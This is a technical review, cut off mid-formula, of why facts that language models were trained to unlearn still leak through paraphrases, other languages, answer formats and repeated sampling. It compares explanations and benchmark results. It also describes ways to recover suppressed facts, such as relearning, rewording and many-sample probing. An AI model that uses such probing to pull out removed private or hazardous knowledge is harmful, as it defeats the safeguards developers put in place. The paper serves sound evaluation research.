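# Why facts leak through paraphrases after language model unlearning: intact storage or incomplete optimization

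## Likelihood-based unlearning and four explanations of paraphrase leakage

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers usually apply it to large language models to comply with privacy law, address copyright or keep dangerous knowledge out of reach. These models produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and many unlearning methods train them further to give the unwanted texts a low probability. This is called likelihood-based unlearning. It works by its own measure, since the model stops completing those texts, but the model often still gives the right answer when someone asks for the same fact in other words.

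Some researchers take this leak as a sign that the fact never left the model's weights. Others suspect that training stopped too soon, that the tests are misleading, or that the model learned only to suppress certain words. A developer who thinks training stopped too soon would train longer, while one who accepts another explanation might look for a different method.

### Forget set, retain set and retrained model

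Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tune (further train) language models on 862 facts about 100 invented people. Suppose a developer has to remove one of these facts, "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", which is unlikely to have been in a model's earlier training data. Wu and colleagues draw 100 facts at random for removal. The texts that state them are the forget set, and the texts for the other 762 are the retain set, whose content the model should keep. Developers often train on the retain set during unlearning to preserve that content.

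Utility is the model's performance on everything it should keep, including material outside the retain set. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, measures utility on three sets increasingly distant from the forgotten material: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world.

The standard reference for complete forgetting is a retrained model, which goes through the same training without the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states the aim of unlearning as making a model behave like this one. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) states it as finding the output distribution closest to the retrained model's among those a method can reach. The retrained model doesn't score zero on the forgotten facts, because it can guess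 some answers. For example, a question about Reid Perry's father suggests a likely surname, so a model that adds a common first name will occasionally be right.

Retraining a large model from scratch is too expensive for most experiments. Researchers therefore tend to fine-tune a model on invented facts, then get the retrained model by repeating only the fine-tuning, without the forget set. However, Deeb and Roger (2024) warn in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that tests on facts learned in a short fine-tuning phase may make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts learned in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its knowledge.

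### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Gradient ascent (GA) is ordinary training in reverse. Wu and colleagues write its update as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t \,\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\ell(\pi_{\theta_t}, x)\big]$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model's weights after $t$ steps, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to text, $D_f$ is the forget set and $\eta_t$ is the step size. The loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the text $x$, so it is large when the text is improbable. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the forget set, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in the weights that raises this average loss fastest. GA adds this term to the weights, whereas ordinary training subtracts it.

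Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced as a more stable replacement, minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response the developer wants to remove, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss flattens, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, the updates become those of GA.

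GA keeps lowering the probability of the forget text even after it becomes improbable, because its loss has no lower bound. NPO multiplies the same gradient by a weight, $W = 2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the text becomes less probable. With $\beta = 1$, a response that has become 99 times less probable than in the original model gets a weight of 0.02.

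In both cases, someone has to decide when to stop. Wu and colleagues control unlearning by the number of GA steps, since more steps remove more knowledge but put more utility at risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, GA in practice often requires early stopping to prevent utility collapse, and the right stopping point varies from case to case with no visible pattern. Many developers add a retain loss, which is ordinary training on the retain set, and tune its weight.

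The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so GA on the Perry sentence lowers the probability of "Richard" after "Reid Perry has", but also of "has" after the name and of "as his father" at the end. Ren and colleagues note that GA treats all these tokens alike, whether or not they relate to the fact. Because "father" comes after the answer in this sentence, GA lowers the probability of "Richard" after a prefix that doesn't mention fathers. No term in the sum involves "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry", the paraphrase that Wu and colleagues give for the same fact. GA can make the model fail on that sentence too only by changing weights that both sentences use.

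### Measuring paraphrase leakage

The trained wording of a fact is its phrasing in the unlearning texts, and any other phrasing is an unseen wording. Maini and colleagues worried early on that unlearning might change a model's outputs only for a particular query and similar ones. Later work gives this concern some support. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that forgetting stays largely confined to the training instances, and *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) finds that how accessible the information remains depends on the type of paraphrase.

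Paraphrase leakage is the unlearned model's accuracy on unseen wordings minus the retrained model's accuracy on the same questions. Suppose a model is trained to forget 100 facts, and each fact is tested with one unseen wording. The unlearned model answers 46 questions correctly and the retrained model, by guessing, answers 6, so leakage is 40 percentage points. On the trained wording, the unlearned model answers 8 correctly and the retrained model again answers 6, a difference that sampling noise alone could produce with so few questions. If the original model answered 80 of the reworded questions correctly, 74 points of its accuracy came from knowledge rather than guessing, and 40 of those points, a little over half, remain after unlearning.

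Subtracting the retrained model's score matters most when guesses are often right. With four answer options, the retrained model would get about 25 of the 100 right by guessing, so a score of 46 would mean about 21 points of leakage.

Scores can also fall too low. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) aims for full removal, which means lowering performance on the forget set as far as possible, regardless of how a retrained model would perform. In the paper's experiments, this aim mostly agreed with that of matching the retrained model. The clear exception came when removing 5 percent of the TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B. NPO came closer to the retrained model than the paper's own methods did, although those methods left less of the text extractable. A model that avoids "Richard" more reliably than a guesser would must still distinguish Richard from other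 names, so accuracy far below the retrained model's can itself be a trace of the fact.

### How a model recalls a fact, and what it means to store one

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, passes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked parts of this computation in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and measured how the prediction changed each time. On their account, a model given the prompt "The father of Reid Perry is" would complete it in three steps. Early feed-forward layers would add information associated with Reid Perry, including his father, to the model's representation of the last token of his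 name. Information about the relation, here fatherhood, would move to the final position, where the model predicts the next word. Attention in the upper layers would then extract "Richard" from the representation of the name.

The roles of attention and feed-forward layers overlap. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads often hold subject-and-attribute pairs themselves, and *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that factual associations in Qwen-based models sit more in attention than in the feed-forward layers. Two wordings of a question still share part of the path to the answer and differ in the rest. Both name Reid Perry, so both can draw on the same loaded representation. An update could disrupt the last part of the path for one wording and leave the shared part intact, or it could damage the shared part, in which case both wordings would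 fail.

Whether the shared part survives is a question about storage, and the word needs a definition that an experiment can apply. Deeb and Roger start from a strict one. Treat the answer to a question as a random variable $Y$, let $\theta$ be the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if and only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

that is, if the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. Imagine many training runs, half on texts that name Richard as the father and half on texts that name Robert. After complete removal, nobody could tell from the weights which texts a given model had read.

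Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger use a test instead. They split the forgotten facts into two groups, T and V, so that the facts in one reveal nothing about those in the other. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on T and check whether it recovers the facts in V. Any that return were hidden rather than removed. This design suggests a working definition of storage, in which an unlearned model still stores a fact if some change to the model or its input, carrying no information about the fact, makes the fact more recoverable than the same change does in the retrained model.

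The clause about information matters because an attack can itself supply the fact. Ren and colleagues describe attacks that adjust a model's numerical input until it gives the right answer, and they cite a finding that such attacks can extract text the model has never seen. Copying internal states from the original model into the unlearned one may also supply the answer. Under this definition, recovering a fact shows that the model stores it, but a failure to recover it may only mean that nobody has tried the right change yet.

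A reworded question counts as a permitted change if it doesn't hint at the answer, so real paraphrase leakage shows that some trace of the fact remains in the weights. The dispute is over how much remains, why it remains, and whether a measured gap between wordings is real.

### Four explanations

The boldest explanation, intact storage, is that unlearning hardly changes the stored fact. The weights still link Reid to Richard Perry much as before, and unlearning has only blocked some routes from question to answer. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) is an early experimental case for this explanation. To test one hypothesis, that unlearning alters the feed-forward vectors that hold the content, the study restored those vectors layer by layer and measured how much knowledge returned. In Ren and colleagues' summary, unlearning worked mainly through coefficients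 near the output and left the stored knowledge in place. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) adds a theoretical argument with two bounds. Changes to the decoder, which turns internal states into words, can make the upper bound on what the outputs reveal about a concept very small. The lower bound on what the hidden states contain depends only on the rest of the network, the backbone. A model's outputs can therefore stop revealing a fact that its hidden states still contain. The bounds don't establish whether GA produces this condition, because GA can change the backbone too.

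According to the under-optimization explanation, facts leak because training stopped too early or its updates became too small. The easiest way to make the forget texts improbable is to alter whatever is specific to their wording, and training does this. The representation shared by all wordings also serves other facts, so altering it reduces utility, and early stopping and the retain loss both protect it. NPO also shrinks its own updates through a weight $W$ that depends only on the probability of the trained wording. Once "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" has become improbable, the updates nearly cease, even if the paraphrase is as probable as before. Wang and colleagues, who analyze such weights, interpret them as a form of early stopping. On this view, leakage would fall to the retrained model's level if training could continue without harming the rest of the model.

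Under the weak-test explanation, some of the gap may come from the tests. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, where the model outputs its most probable next token. For example, after unlearning, the trained wording might give the correct answer, "Richard", a probability of 0.30 and "Robert" 0.35, while an unseen wording gives "Richard" 0.35 and "Robert" 0.30. A greedy test would show the fact as forgotten under the trained wording and retained under the unseen one, although the probability of "Richard" differs by only 0.05. Ren and colleagues warn that greedy decoding can underestimate what a model retains for this reason. Multiple-choice questions can overestimate it if scores are not corrected for guessing. If this explanation is right, trained and unseen wordings should look much more alike when tests measure probabilities and correct for guessing, though the level of retention they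 share could be high or low.

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, argue for a narrower explanation, keyword suppression, in which the model withholds the answer only where particular words, answer tokens or sentence templates occur. They suspect that current methods only lower the probability of surface tokens. A model that has learned not to produce "1947" in texts about the writer Stephen King may still pick option A when A stands for 1947, because training never lowered the probability of the letter. Their unlearning targets are 200 famous people who appear in the models' pretraining data, so they have no retrained model for comparison and report how far the probability of the right answer drops. Researchers differ on what triggers the suppression. Ren and colleagues describe forget-set content in the prompt as a signal that makes the model act ignorant,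 strongly enough to spoil its answer to an ordinary question beside that content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points to the template of the answer and finds that the name itself is largely unaffected.

### How the explanations fit together

A single model can fit all four explanations because they describe different things. Intact storage describes the state of the weights, under-optimization a cause in training, the weak-test explanation a problem of measurement, and keyword suppression how far the suppression extends. Suppose a developer runs GA on the Perry sentence and stops when accuracy on the retain set has dropped by 5 percent, the limit that Deeb and Roger allow in their main comparison. By then the updates have made "Richard" improbable after "Reid Perry has", mostly through small changes in late layers, and have left the early layers that connect Reid with Richard almost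 unchanged. Storage is intact because optimization was incomplete, and the suppression covers only one sentence pattern. A greedy test on the trained wording makes the forgetting look more thorough than it is, because it registers only that another name now ranks first.

They still differ in what they predict if unlearning continues for longer. Under-optimization predicts that leakage would fall for all wordings together, while intact storage in its strong form predicts that more routes would close but new wordings would keep getting through. Relearning, which means fine-tuning the unlearned model on other data to see whether forgotten facts return, separates the two less well, since a fact that unlearning never reached and a fact behind a closed route should both come back easily. Internal readout means looking for the answer in the hidden states instead of the output. One such method, activation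 patching, copies internal states from one model run into another to test which of them carry a fact. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses it to compare the original, retrained and unlearned models. The table gives each explanation in its strong form, taken alone.

| Explanation | Unseen wordings | Longer unlearning | Internal readout | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
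| Intact storage (state of the weights) | Many succeed at close to the original rate | Closes more routes, but new wordings still get through until utility collapses | Finds the answer well above the retrained model's level, even for the trained wording | Other, independent facts are enough to bring the forgotten ones back |
| Under-optimization (cause in training) | Leak most where they share least with the trained wording | Leakage falls towards zero if utility holds | Finds a trace that shrinks as training goes on | Easy after short unlearning, harder after long unlearning |
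| Weak tests (measurement) | The gap to the trained wording shrinks under matched formats, sampling and correction for guessing | The size of the gap depends on the scoring rule as much as on the number of steps | Finds facts that greedy tests missed, and nothing where the model only guessed | Missed facts return; guessed ones do no better than in the retrained model |
| Keyword suppression (scope) | Succeed without the cue and fail with it, even on retained facts | Strengthens the response to the cue and changes little elsewhere | Finds the answer in earlier layers, with a late drop when the cue is present | Text that restores the suppressed words or template is enough, even if it contains no related fact |

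## Tests with reworded questions

The most direct test for paraphrase leakage is to ask an unlearned model for the same fact in several ways. Researchers have varied the question format, language, script and sentence structure, and have often found large gaps between versions. The size of a gap also depends on how they score the answers, because some tests underestimate what the model still knows and others overestimate it.

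### Question formats

Ye and colleagues built a benchmark, ORT, that asks about 200 famous people in four formats. The first uses plain questions, and the second uses fill-in-the-blank statements. The third tests the same facts as the second with multiple-choice questions, which the model answers with a letter. In the fourth, the model answers the plain questions one character at a time, so its output tokens differ from those in the unlearning texts. The score is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

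The study compared four unlearning methods. GA and NPO train on ordinary text about each person. Refusal training uses questions paired with answers such as "I don't know". Direct preference optimization (DPO) does the same and also makes the model's original answer less probable.

On Llama-3-8B, GA cut the probability of the correct answer by 48.95 percent on fill-in-the-blank questions but by only 20.03 percent on multiple choice. Refusal training cut it by 58.12 percent on plain questions, which most resemble its training data, by 34.03 percent on fill-in-the-blank questions and by about 5 percent on multiple choice. The table gives the full results for this model, with the percentage fall on the forget set first in each cell and the fall on the retain set second.

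| Method | Plain questions | Blanks | Multiple choice | Spelled-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 42.5 / 8.4 | 49.0 / 21.0 | 20.0 / 8.4 | 14.6 / 4.2 |
| NPO | 46.8 / 6.4 | 53.4 / 21.3 | 19.6 / 6.9 | 17.3 / 5.3 |
| Refusal training | 58.1 / 48.1 | 34.0 / 29.1 | 5.7 / 5.3 | 19.2 / 13.9 |
| DPO | 48.9 / 33.0 | 27.3 / 20.4 | 4.5 / 1.2 | 11.6 / 6.1 |

Comparing plain questions with spelled-out answers is useful because both test the same knowledge and the original model does about equally well on them. It gave the correct answer a probability of 46 percent on plain questions and 42 percent when spelling. After GA, these figures were 27 and 36 percent, so spelling became the easier format.

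Refusal training seems to have taught the model to refuse plain questions more than to forget anyone. The model's score on plain questions about the forgotten people fell 58 percent, the largest fall in the table, but its score on plain questions about people it should remember (the retain set) also fell 48 percent. Ye and colleagues saw it refuse questions that had nothing to do with the forgotten people. Its scores on two general multiple-choice benchmarks hardly changed, but its score on TriviaQA, which requires free-form answers, dropped considerably.

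The formats also rank differently on Mistral-7B. GA cut multiple choice by only 3 percent and spelled-out answers by 55 percent, the reverse of what one would expect if unfamiliar answer tokens always let the fact through. But Mistral had largely lost the ability to spell out answers about anyone. Spelled-out answers fell by 42 percent on the retain set with GA, and with NPO they fell by 80 percent on the forget set and 72 percent on the retain set.

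In a second design, researchers divide the questions about each fact into two sets, unlearn one set and test the model on both. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* applies this design to claims from scientific papers in Dolma, a text collection used to train the OLMo models. One claim is that fine-tuning a multilingual system on English job titles improves how it ranks skills for English titles but worsens how it ranks them for titles in other languages. For each claim, GPT-5 wrote two questions in each of four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank with two options, and a pair of statements where the model judges whether one explains the other. The benchmark covers 170 claims from computer science, 127 from medicine and 141 from papers that journals later retracted.

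Unlearning the first set of questions on the computer science claims with gradient difference, which is GA plus a retain loss, lowered OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on that set from 94 to 58 percent, but on the second set only from 89 to 88 percent. When Llama-3-8B unlearned the second set, its accuracy fell from 78 to 38 percent on that set and from 94 to 89 percent on the first. Losses, which reflect changes in probability that accuracy can miss, show a similar pattern. On OLMo, gradient difference raised the loss by an average of 7.84 on medical questions from the first set and 0.36 on those from the second.

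Some of the study's runs don't fit this pattern. When Llama-3-8B unlearned the first set of medical questions with NPO and a retain loss, accuracy fell from 72 to 27 percent on that set and from 56 to 15 percent on the other. With the same method on the retracted claims, accuracy fell from 85 to 33 percent on the first set and from 76 to 13 percent on the other. Forgetting carried over in both cases, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, dropped from about 65 percent to 47 and 51 percent. This fits the under-optimization explanation. In the medical run, accuracy on the retained questions rose, so testing only those questions would not have revealed the loss of general knowledge.

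After OLMo unlearned the second set of computer science questions with gradient difference, it lost 6 points on that set and 16 points on the first. Scores therefore do not always fall less on the unseen questions, and a single run in one direction is weak evidence.

### Languages and sentence structures

Neither of these benchmarks has a retrained model, but *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* has one for every model it tests. The study took the invented authors of TOFU and material from a second benchmark, translated them, and fine-tuned three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) in 27 languages each. It unlearned the facts in the language in which the model had learned them and then asked for them in up to 174 combinations of language and script. It scores what remains as

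$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{retrained}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{retrained}}}$$

where each $p$ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct answers, adjusted for their length. $R$ is 1 if unlearning changed nothing and 0 if the unlearned model does no better than the retrained one. Removal is $1 - R$. Training stopped as soon as the model had reached 95 percent removal in the trained language, so that a method couldn't look good in other languages simply by running for longer.

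With three methods, removal in the trained language was 97 to 100 percent, as the stopping rule requires. It was still 91 to 96 percent when only the question was in another language. When both question and answer were in another language, removal fell to 82 percent for SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no reference model, and to 64 percent for RMU, which disrupts internal states instead of lowering the probability of text. The language of the answer matters more here than the language of the question, which would make sense if unlearning mainly suppresses particular answer tokens. But that can't be the whole reason, because RMU doesn't target answer tokens and had the largest gap.

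With gradient difference, removal in other languages averaged 111 percent, which means that the correct answers became less probable than in the retrained model, which had never seen the facts. Some leaks remained. In each model's worst language, an average of 26 percent of the access was left, compared with 49 percent for SimNPO and 75 percent for RMU. But in 12 of the 70 gradient-difference models that the study checked for this, no other language stayed above the retrained model's level. The rarity of a language doesn't fully explain the leaks, since Russian, which has plenty of training text, was the worst language for 27 of the 70 RMU models.

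The study also reworded the English questions in up to 25 ways. Some changes replace a word with a synonym, while others turn a question into an instruction or move information into a subordinate clause. After unlearning with SimNPO, questions with a changed modal verb (for instance, "Who might Reid Perry's father be?") ranked first in all three model families. The models gave the correct answer a higher probability with this wording than with competing paraphrases of the same question 67.6 percent of the time.

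These win rates rank paraphrase types against each other but don't measure how much any type leaks. A type could win every comparison with a probability of 0.02 against 0.01. Modal-verb questions already ranked first before unlearning, with a win rate of 77.7 percent, and their lead shrank afterward, so they seem to have been good questions from the start.

After unlearning, win rates rose for paraphrases that rebuild the sentence, such as those with a different clause structure (from 37.3 to 44.2 percent) or a subordinate clause (from 54.5 to 58.8 percent). The win rate for synonym replacements, which keep the sentence pattern, fell from around 52 to around 46 percent. Unlearning may therefore have affected the sentence pattern more than the individual words, but the evidence is limited because some pairs of paraphrase types share as few as 12 questions.

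### Knowledge that a single answer misses

According to the weak-test explanation, greedy decoding can make the trained wording look more thoroughly forgotten than it is. Suppose an unlearned model gives the right answer with probability 0.05 each time someone samples from it. The most probable answer is a wrong one, so a greedy test records the fact as forgotten. In 64 independent samples, however, the chance of at least one right answer is

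$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$$

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$ samples. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the $k$ is right. To estimate it, they draw 200 samples for each question and calculate the proportion of all possible groups of $k$ that contain a right answer. With $c$ right answers among $n$ samples, that proportion is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

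Average accuracy over single samples can't replace this measure. If a model has a 5 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, 64 samples per question will expose about 96 of the facts. A model that always answers five of the questions correctly and never the other 95 has the same average, but it exposes only five facts however many times it is sampled.

Part of the effect comes from how models generate text. Reisizadeh and colleagues show a case where suppressing the answer's first token, "1", was enough to hide the rest, because greedy decoding never picks that token. Once sampling produces it, the model assigns high probability to the remaining tokens, "3" and "years".

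The amount of leakage that repeated sampling finds depends heavily on the sampling settings. Temperature makes the probabilities of the next token more or less even, and top-p excludes the least probable tokens. At a top-p of 0.2, sampling is limited to the few most probable tokens that together reach 20 percent, often just one. Leakage on TOFU hardly grew with the number of samples at this setting, even at a temperature of 1, but it grew quickly at a top-p of 1, which excludes no tokens. An evaluator who samples many times with a low top-p is therefore still running something close to a greedy test.

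Repeated sampling also gives guesses more chances. A retrained model that guesses correctly with probability 0.02 per sample has a 73 percent chance of at least one correct answer in 64 samples. The unlearned model's 96 percent would then be much weaker evidence of leakage, and if both models had a per-sample probability of 0.05, it would be no evidence at all. Researchers therefore have to give both models exactly the same test. With enough samples both models approach 100 percent, so a very large $k$ can also hide a real difference.

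Reisizadeh and colleagues include the retrained model in their TOFU results for Llama-3.2-1B. The first four numeric columns show leak@k with temperature and top-p both set to 1. The last two show $R$ calculated from these scores, which measures how much of the original model's advantage over the retrained one remains.

| Samples per question | Original | Retrained | Gradient difference | NPO | $R$, gradient difference | $R$, NPO |
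|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.169 | 0.261 | 0.206 | 77% | 31% |
| 8 | 0.635 | 0.380 | 0.570 | 0.476 | 75% | 38% |
| 32 | 0.791 | 0.508 | 0.725 | 0.629 | 77% | 43% |
| 128 | 0.886 | 0.622 | 0.835 | 0.745 | 81% | 47% |

NPO's score rises from 0.206 with one sample to 0.745 with 128. The retrained model's score rises from 0.169 to 0.622 without any knowledge of the forget set, so more than four fifths of NPO's rise would have occurred anyway. Repeated sampling does expose some knowledge that a single answer misses, since NPO keeps 31 percent of the original model's advantage over the retrained model with one sample and 47 percent with 128. With gradient difference, most of the advantage is visible from the first sample.

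Some methods score below the retrained model. Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, which repeatedly adds the model's leaked answers to the forget set, scores 0.041 with 128 samples, compared with 0.622 for the retrained model. With a gap this large, the unlearned model must be avoiding the right answers. They also found that leakage on news articles increased with more samples, while results on hazardous knowledge varied between methods.

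Whether a right answer among 128 samples amounts to a leak depends on whether the person asking can check candidates. If they can, say by trying out passwords, the list would be very useful. Otherwise, they can't tell which sample is right unless it comes up more often than the others.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) varies the question instead of drawing more samples. Other language models write up to 15 paraphrases of each question. The unlearned model answers each paraphrase twice, once on its own and once after three unrelated question-answer pairs, which encourage it to answer instead of refusing. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the answers. Scoring is worst-case, so a fact counts as forgotten only if every answer is wrong.

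On a data set of little-known facts, trying many phrasings of each question raised measured accuracy by up to 43 percent for unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and by 31 percent for the original model, which had no suppression to get around. Many attempts help any model, because a model often knows something and still fails on one particular phrasing. The increase after unlearning should therefore be compared with the increase before it. Here, much of the gain after unlearning seems to come from the extra attempts.

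Worst-case scoring is the right test for a developer who has promised that nobody can retrieve a fact. But it doesn't isolate the effect of rewording, because it changes the number of attempts along with the wording. Comparing 15 samples from the trained wording with one sample from each of 15 paraphrases would isolate that effect.

After unlearning with Singh and colleagues' own method, the model's worst-case accuracy on the little-known facts in their test is 0 percent, and its answers to other requests stay close in quality to the original model's. So an unlearned model doesn't have to leak facts under ordinary paraphrases. But the method trains the model to reply "No idea", and a model that still stored the facts but gave this reply to every paraphrase would also score 0 percent.

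### Right answers without knowledge

Many of the formats in these studies let a model score well by guessing. In the scientific-claims benchmark, a model that knows nothing would get half of the true-or-false questions, half of the two-option blanks and a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. A side experiment in the study put the four options of ten multiple-choice questions in all 24 possible orders. The original model answered 94.6 percent of the 240 versions correctly and the unlearned one 47.5 percent. If pure guessing scores 25 percent, the model fell from 93 percent to 30 percent of the way between guessing and a perfect score. It therefore kept about half of its raw accuracy but only about a third of its accuracy above guessing.

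The same correction narrows the main gap in ORT. If its multiple-choice questions have four options, forgetting should not push the probability of the correct letter much below 25 percent. GA lowered it from 71.5 to 57.2 percent on Llama, which is a 20 percent fall but 31 percent of the distance to that floor. The fall on blanks was 49 percent, so the gap between the formats shrinks from 29 points to 18. Guessing is an even bigger problem under worst-case scoring, because a model that guesses independently among four options on nine paraphrases has a 92 percent chance of being right at least once. Singh and colleagues avoid yes-or-no questions in their own data set.

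True-or-false questions can distort a comparison in another way. For the claim about job titles, one question states the claim correctly, so the answer is "True". The other says that the system improves for all languages, so the answer is "False". If a developer unlearns the first question, "True" becomes less probable and "False" more probable, and this may well carry over to the second question because its wording is similar. The model would then answer the second question correctly partly because of the unlearning. This could help explain why Llama's accuracy on the second set of computer science questions sometimes went up after it unlearned the first, in one case from 78 to 86 percent.

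Accuracy can also fall far below chance. After Llama unlearned the second set of questions about retracted papers with NPO and a retain loss, it answered only 1.8 percent of them correctly, much less than guessing would achieve in these formats. It could still handle the formats, because it got 96 percent right on other questions about the same papers. It had learned either to pick wrong answers or to give no valid answer when one of these claims came up, which is different from not knowing the answer.

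A question may give away part or all of its answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues quote a question about a news article that asks which bus route will replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The answer is 669. The retrained model, which never trained on the article, produced 669 in one of 64 samples, probably because a new route number is likely to be close to the old one. Without the retrained model for comparison, an evaluator would have attributed the same answer from an unlearned model to memory.

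Scores based on text overlap add errors of their own. ROUGE-L, which many benchmarks use, counts how many words two texts share in the same order. The reference answers in TOFU are whole sentences that mostly repeat the question. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, the question gives an author's place and date of birth and asks for his name. The reference answer repeats both details and names Moshe Ben-David, while the retrained model's answer repeats them and names Amos Golan. If the date and the surname count as one word each, the model's answer matches 10 of the reference answer's 13 words in order, so its ROUGE-L score would wrongly suggest a serious leak.

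Overlap scores can also miss a leak when the model gives the right answer in different words from the reference. Singh and colleagues found that ROUGE-L agreed poorly with human judgments on 360 questions, while their judge model agreed with them almost perfectly. Reisizadeh and colleagues likewise use models to check the meaning of TOFU answers, but they keep word overlap for news questions, where the reference answer is often a single keyword.

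Judge models still need checking, especially for partial leaks. In the 174-language study, the judge and a human rater agreed on whether the model had revealed everything for 95 percent of facts, but the judge found partial or full disclosure 11 percentage points less often than the human did. A strict yes-or-no score can miss partial leaks altogether. In one of Reisizadeh and colleagues' examples, an unlearned model answered the question about Moshe Ben-David with "Yossi Ben-David", which they count as successful unlearning. The model might have made a lucky guess at an Israeli surname, or it might have retained half of the fact.

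### How much of the gap remains

In ORT, the smaller fall on multiple choice than on blanks doesn't show that the forgetting was tied to the wording of the training texts. Multiple-choice answers seem to move less under any update, whether or not the question is about a forgotten person. On Llama, the fall after GA was 2.3 times as large on the forget set as on the retain set for blanks, and 2.4 times as large for multiple choice. On Mistral, the ratios were 2.6 and 2.5. Even Ye and colleagues' own method, which redirects the model's internal concept of a person without training on any text, cut the probability by 60 percent on blanks and only 25 percent on multiple choice. Facts do still leak after GA, since Mistral picks the correct letter with a probability of 66 percent.

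The comparison between plain questions and spelled-out answers is more reliable. On Llama, GA lowered the score on the forget set 5.0 times as much as on the retain set for plain questions, and 3.5 times as much for spelled-out answers. For NPO, the ratios were 7.4 and 3.3. Guessing among options doesn't affect this comparison, and greedy decoding can't explain the difference because the score is a probability. On Mistral, the general damage to spelling makes the same comparison hard to interpret.

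The cleanest test is a small experiment in the 174-language study that uses two ways of writing Hindi. The researchers unlearned facts using questions in either the native script or Roman letters, always with answers in the native script, and then tested both kinds of question. Each script was suppressed much more strongly when the unlearning had used it. This can't be explained by one script simply being easier for the model, because that would favor the same script whichever one was used for unlearning. The advantage of using the same script for unlearning and testing was 6.05 units of log-probability for SimNPO, a factor of more than 400 in probability, and 8.26 units for RMU. In one example, the probability of the answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Roman letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in the native script.

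Poor scoring can't produce this result, because the facts, answers and scoring method are the same for both wordings. Weak tests therefore can't fully explain the gap between wordings. They do explain a good part of the headline figures, including most of the rise under repeated sampling and probably much of the difference between blanks and multiple choice. Models also often retain more under the trained wording than a test with greedy decoding suggests. After NPO, for example, between a third and a half of the original model's advantage remained on TOFU questions of the kind used in NPO training.

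The size of the gap is less certain for ordinary English paraphrases. "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" and "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry" share nearly all their tokens, while texts in different scripts share almost none, so unlearning one paraphrase should affect the other far more than it would affect a translation into another script. The 174-language study measures removal against a retrained model for translations, but it gives only the rankings for its English paraphrases.

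## Prompt experiments on keywords and sentence templates

When an unlearned model fails on one wording of a question but succeeds on another, something in the failing prompt must trigger the suppression. Researchers have looked for the trigger by making small changes to the prompt, such as deleting a word, emphasizing it, or writing the start of the answer for the model. The keyword-suppression explanation combines three predictions about the results, and each needs its own test.

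Suppose a developer runs GA on the question "Who is Reid Perry's father?" with the answer "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". The model might then rely less on the words "Reid Perry" and "father" in the question. It might use them as before but avoid the token "Richard". Or it might avoid the sentence template "The father of ... is" and so never reach the place where the name belongs.

All of these would look the same in a test with the trained question, but a different prompt should get around each one. If the model neglects words in the question, emphasizing them should bring the answer back. If it avoids the template, it should produce the name when the prompt already includes "The father of Reid Perry is". If it avoids "Richard" itself, neither change should help much, though the model might still pick the right option letter, as models did in the multiple-choice part of ORT.

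### Words in the question

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measure how much each token in a question supports the model's answer. Their method, UNPACT, deletes one token at a time and calculates

$$C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) - LP(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y)$$

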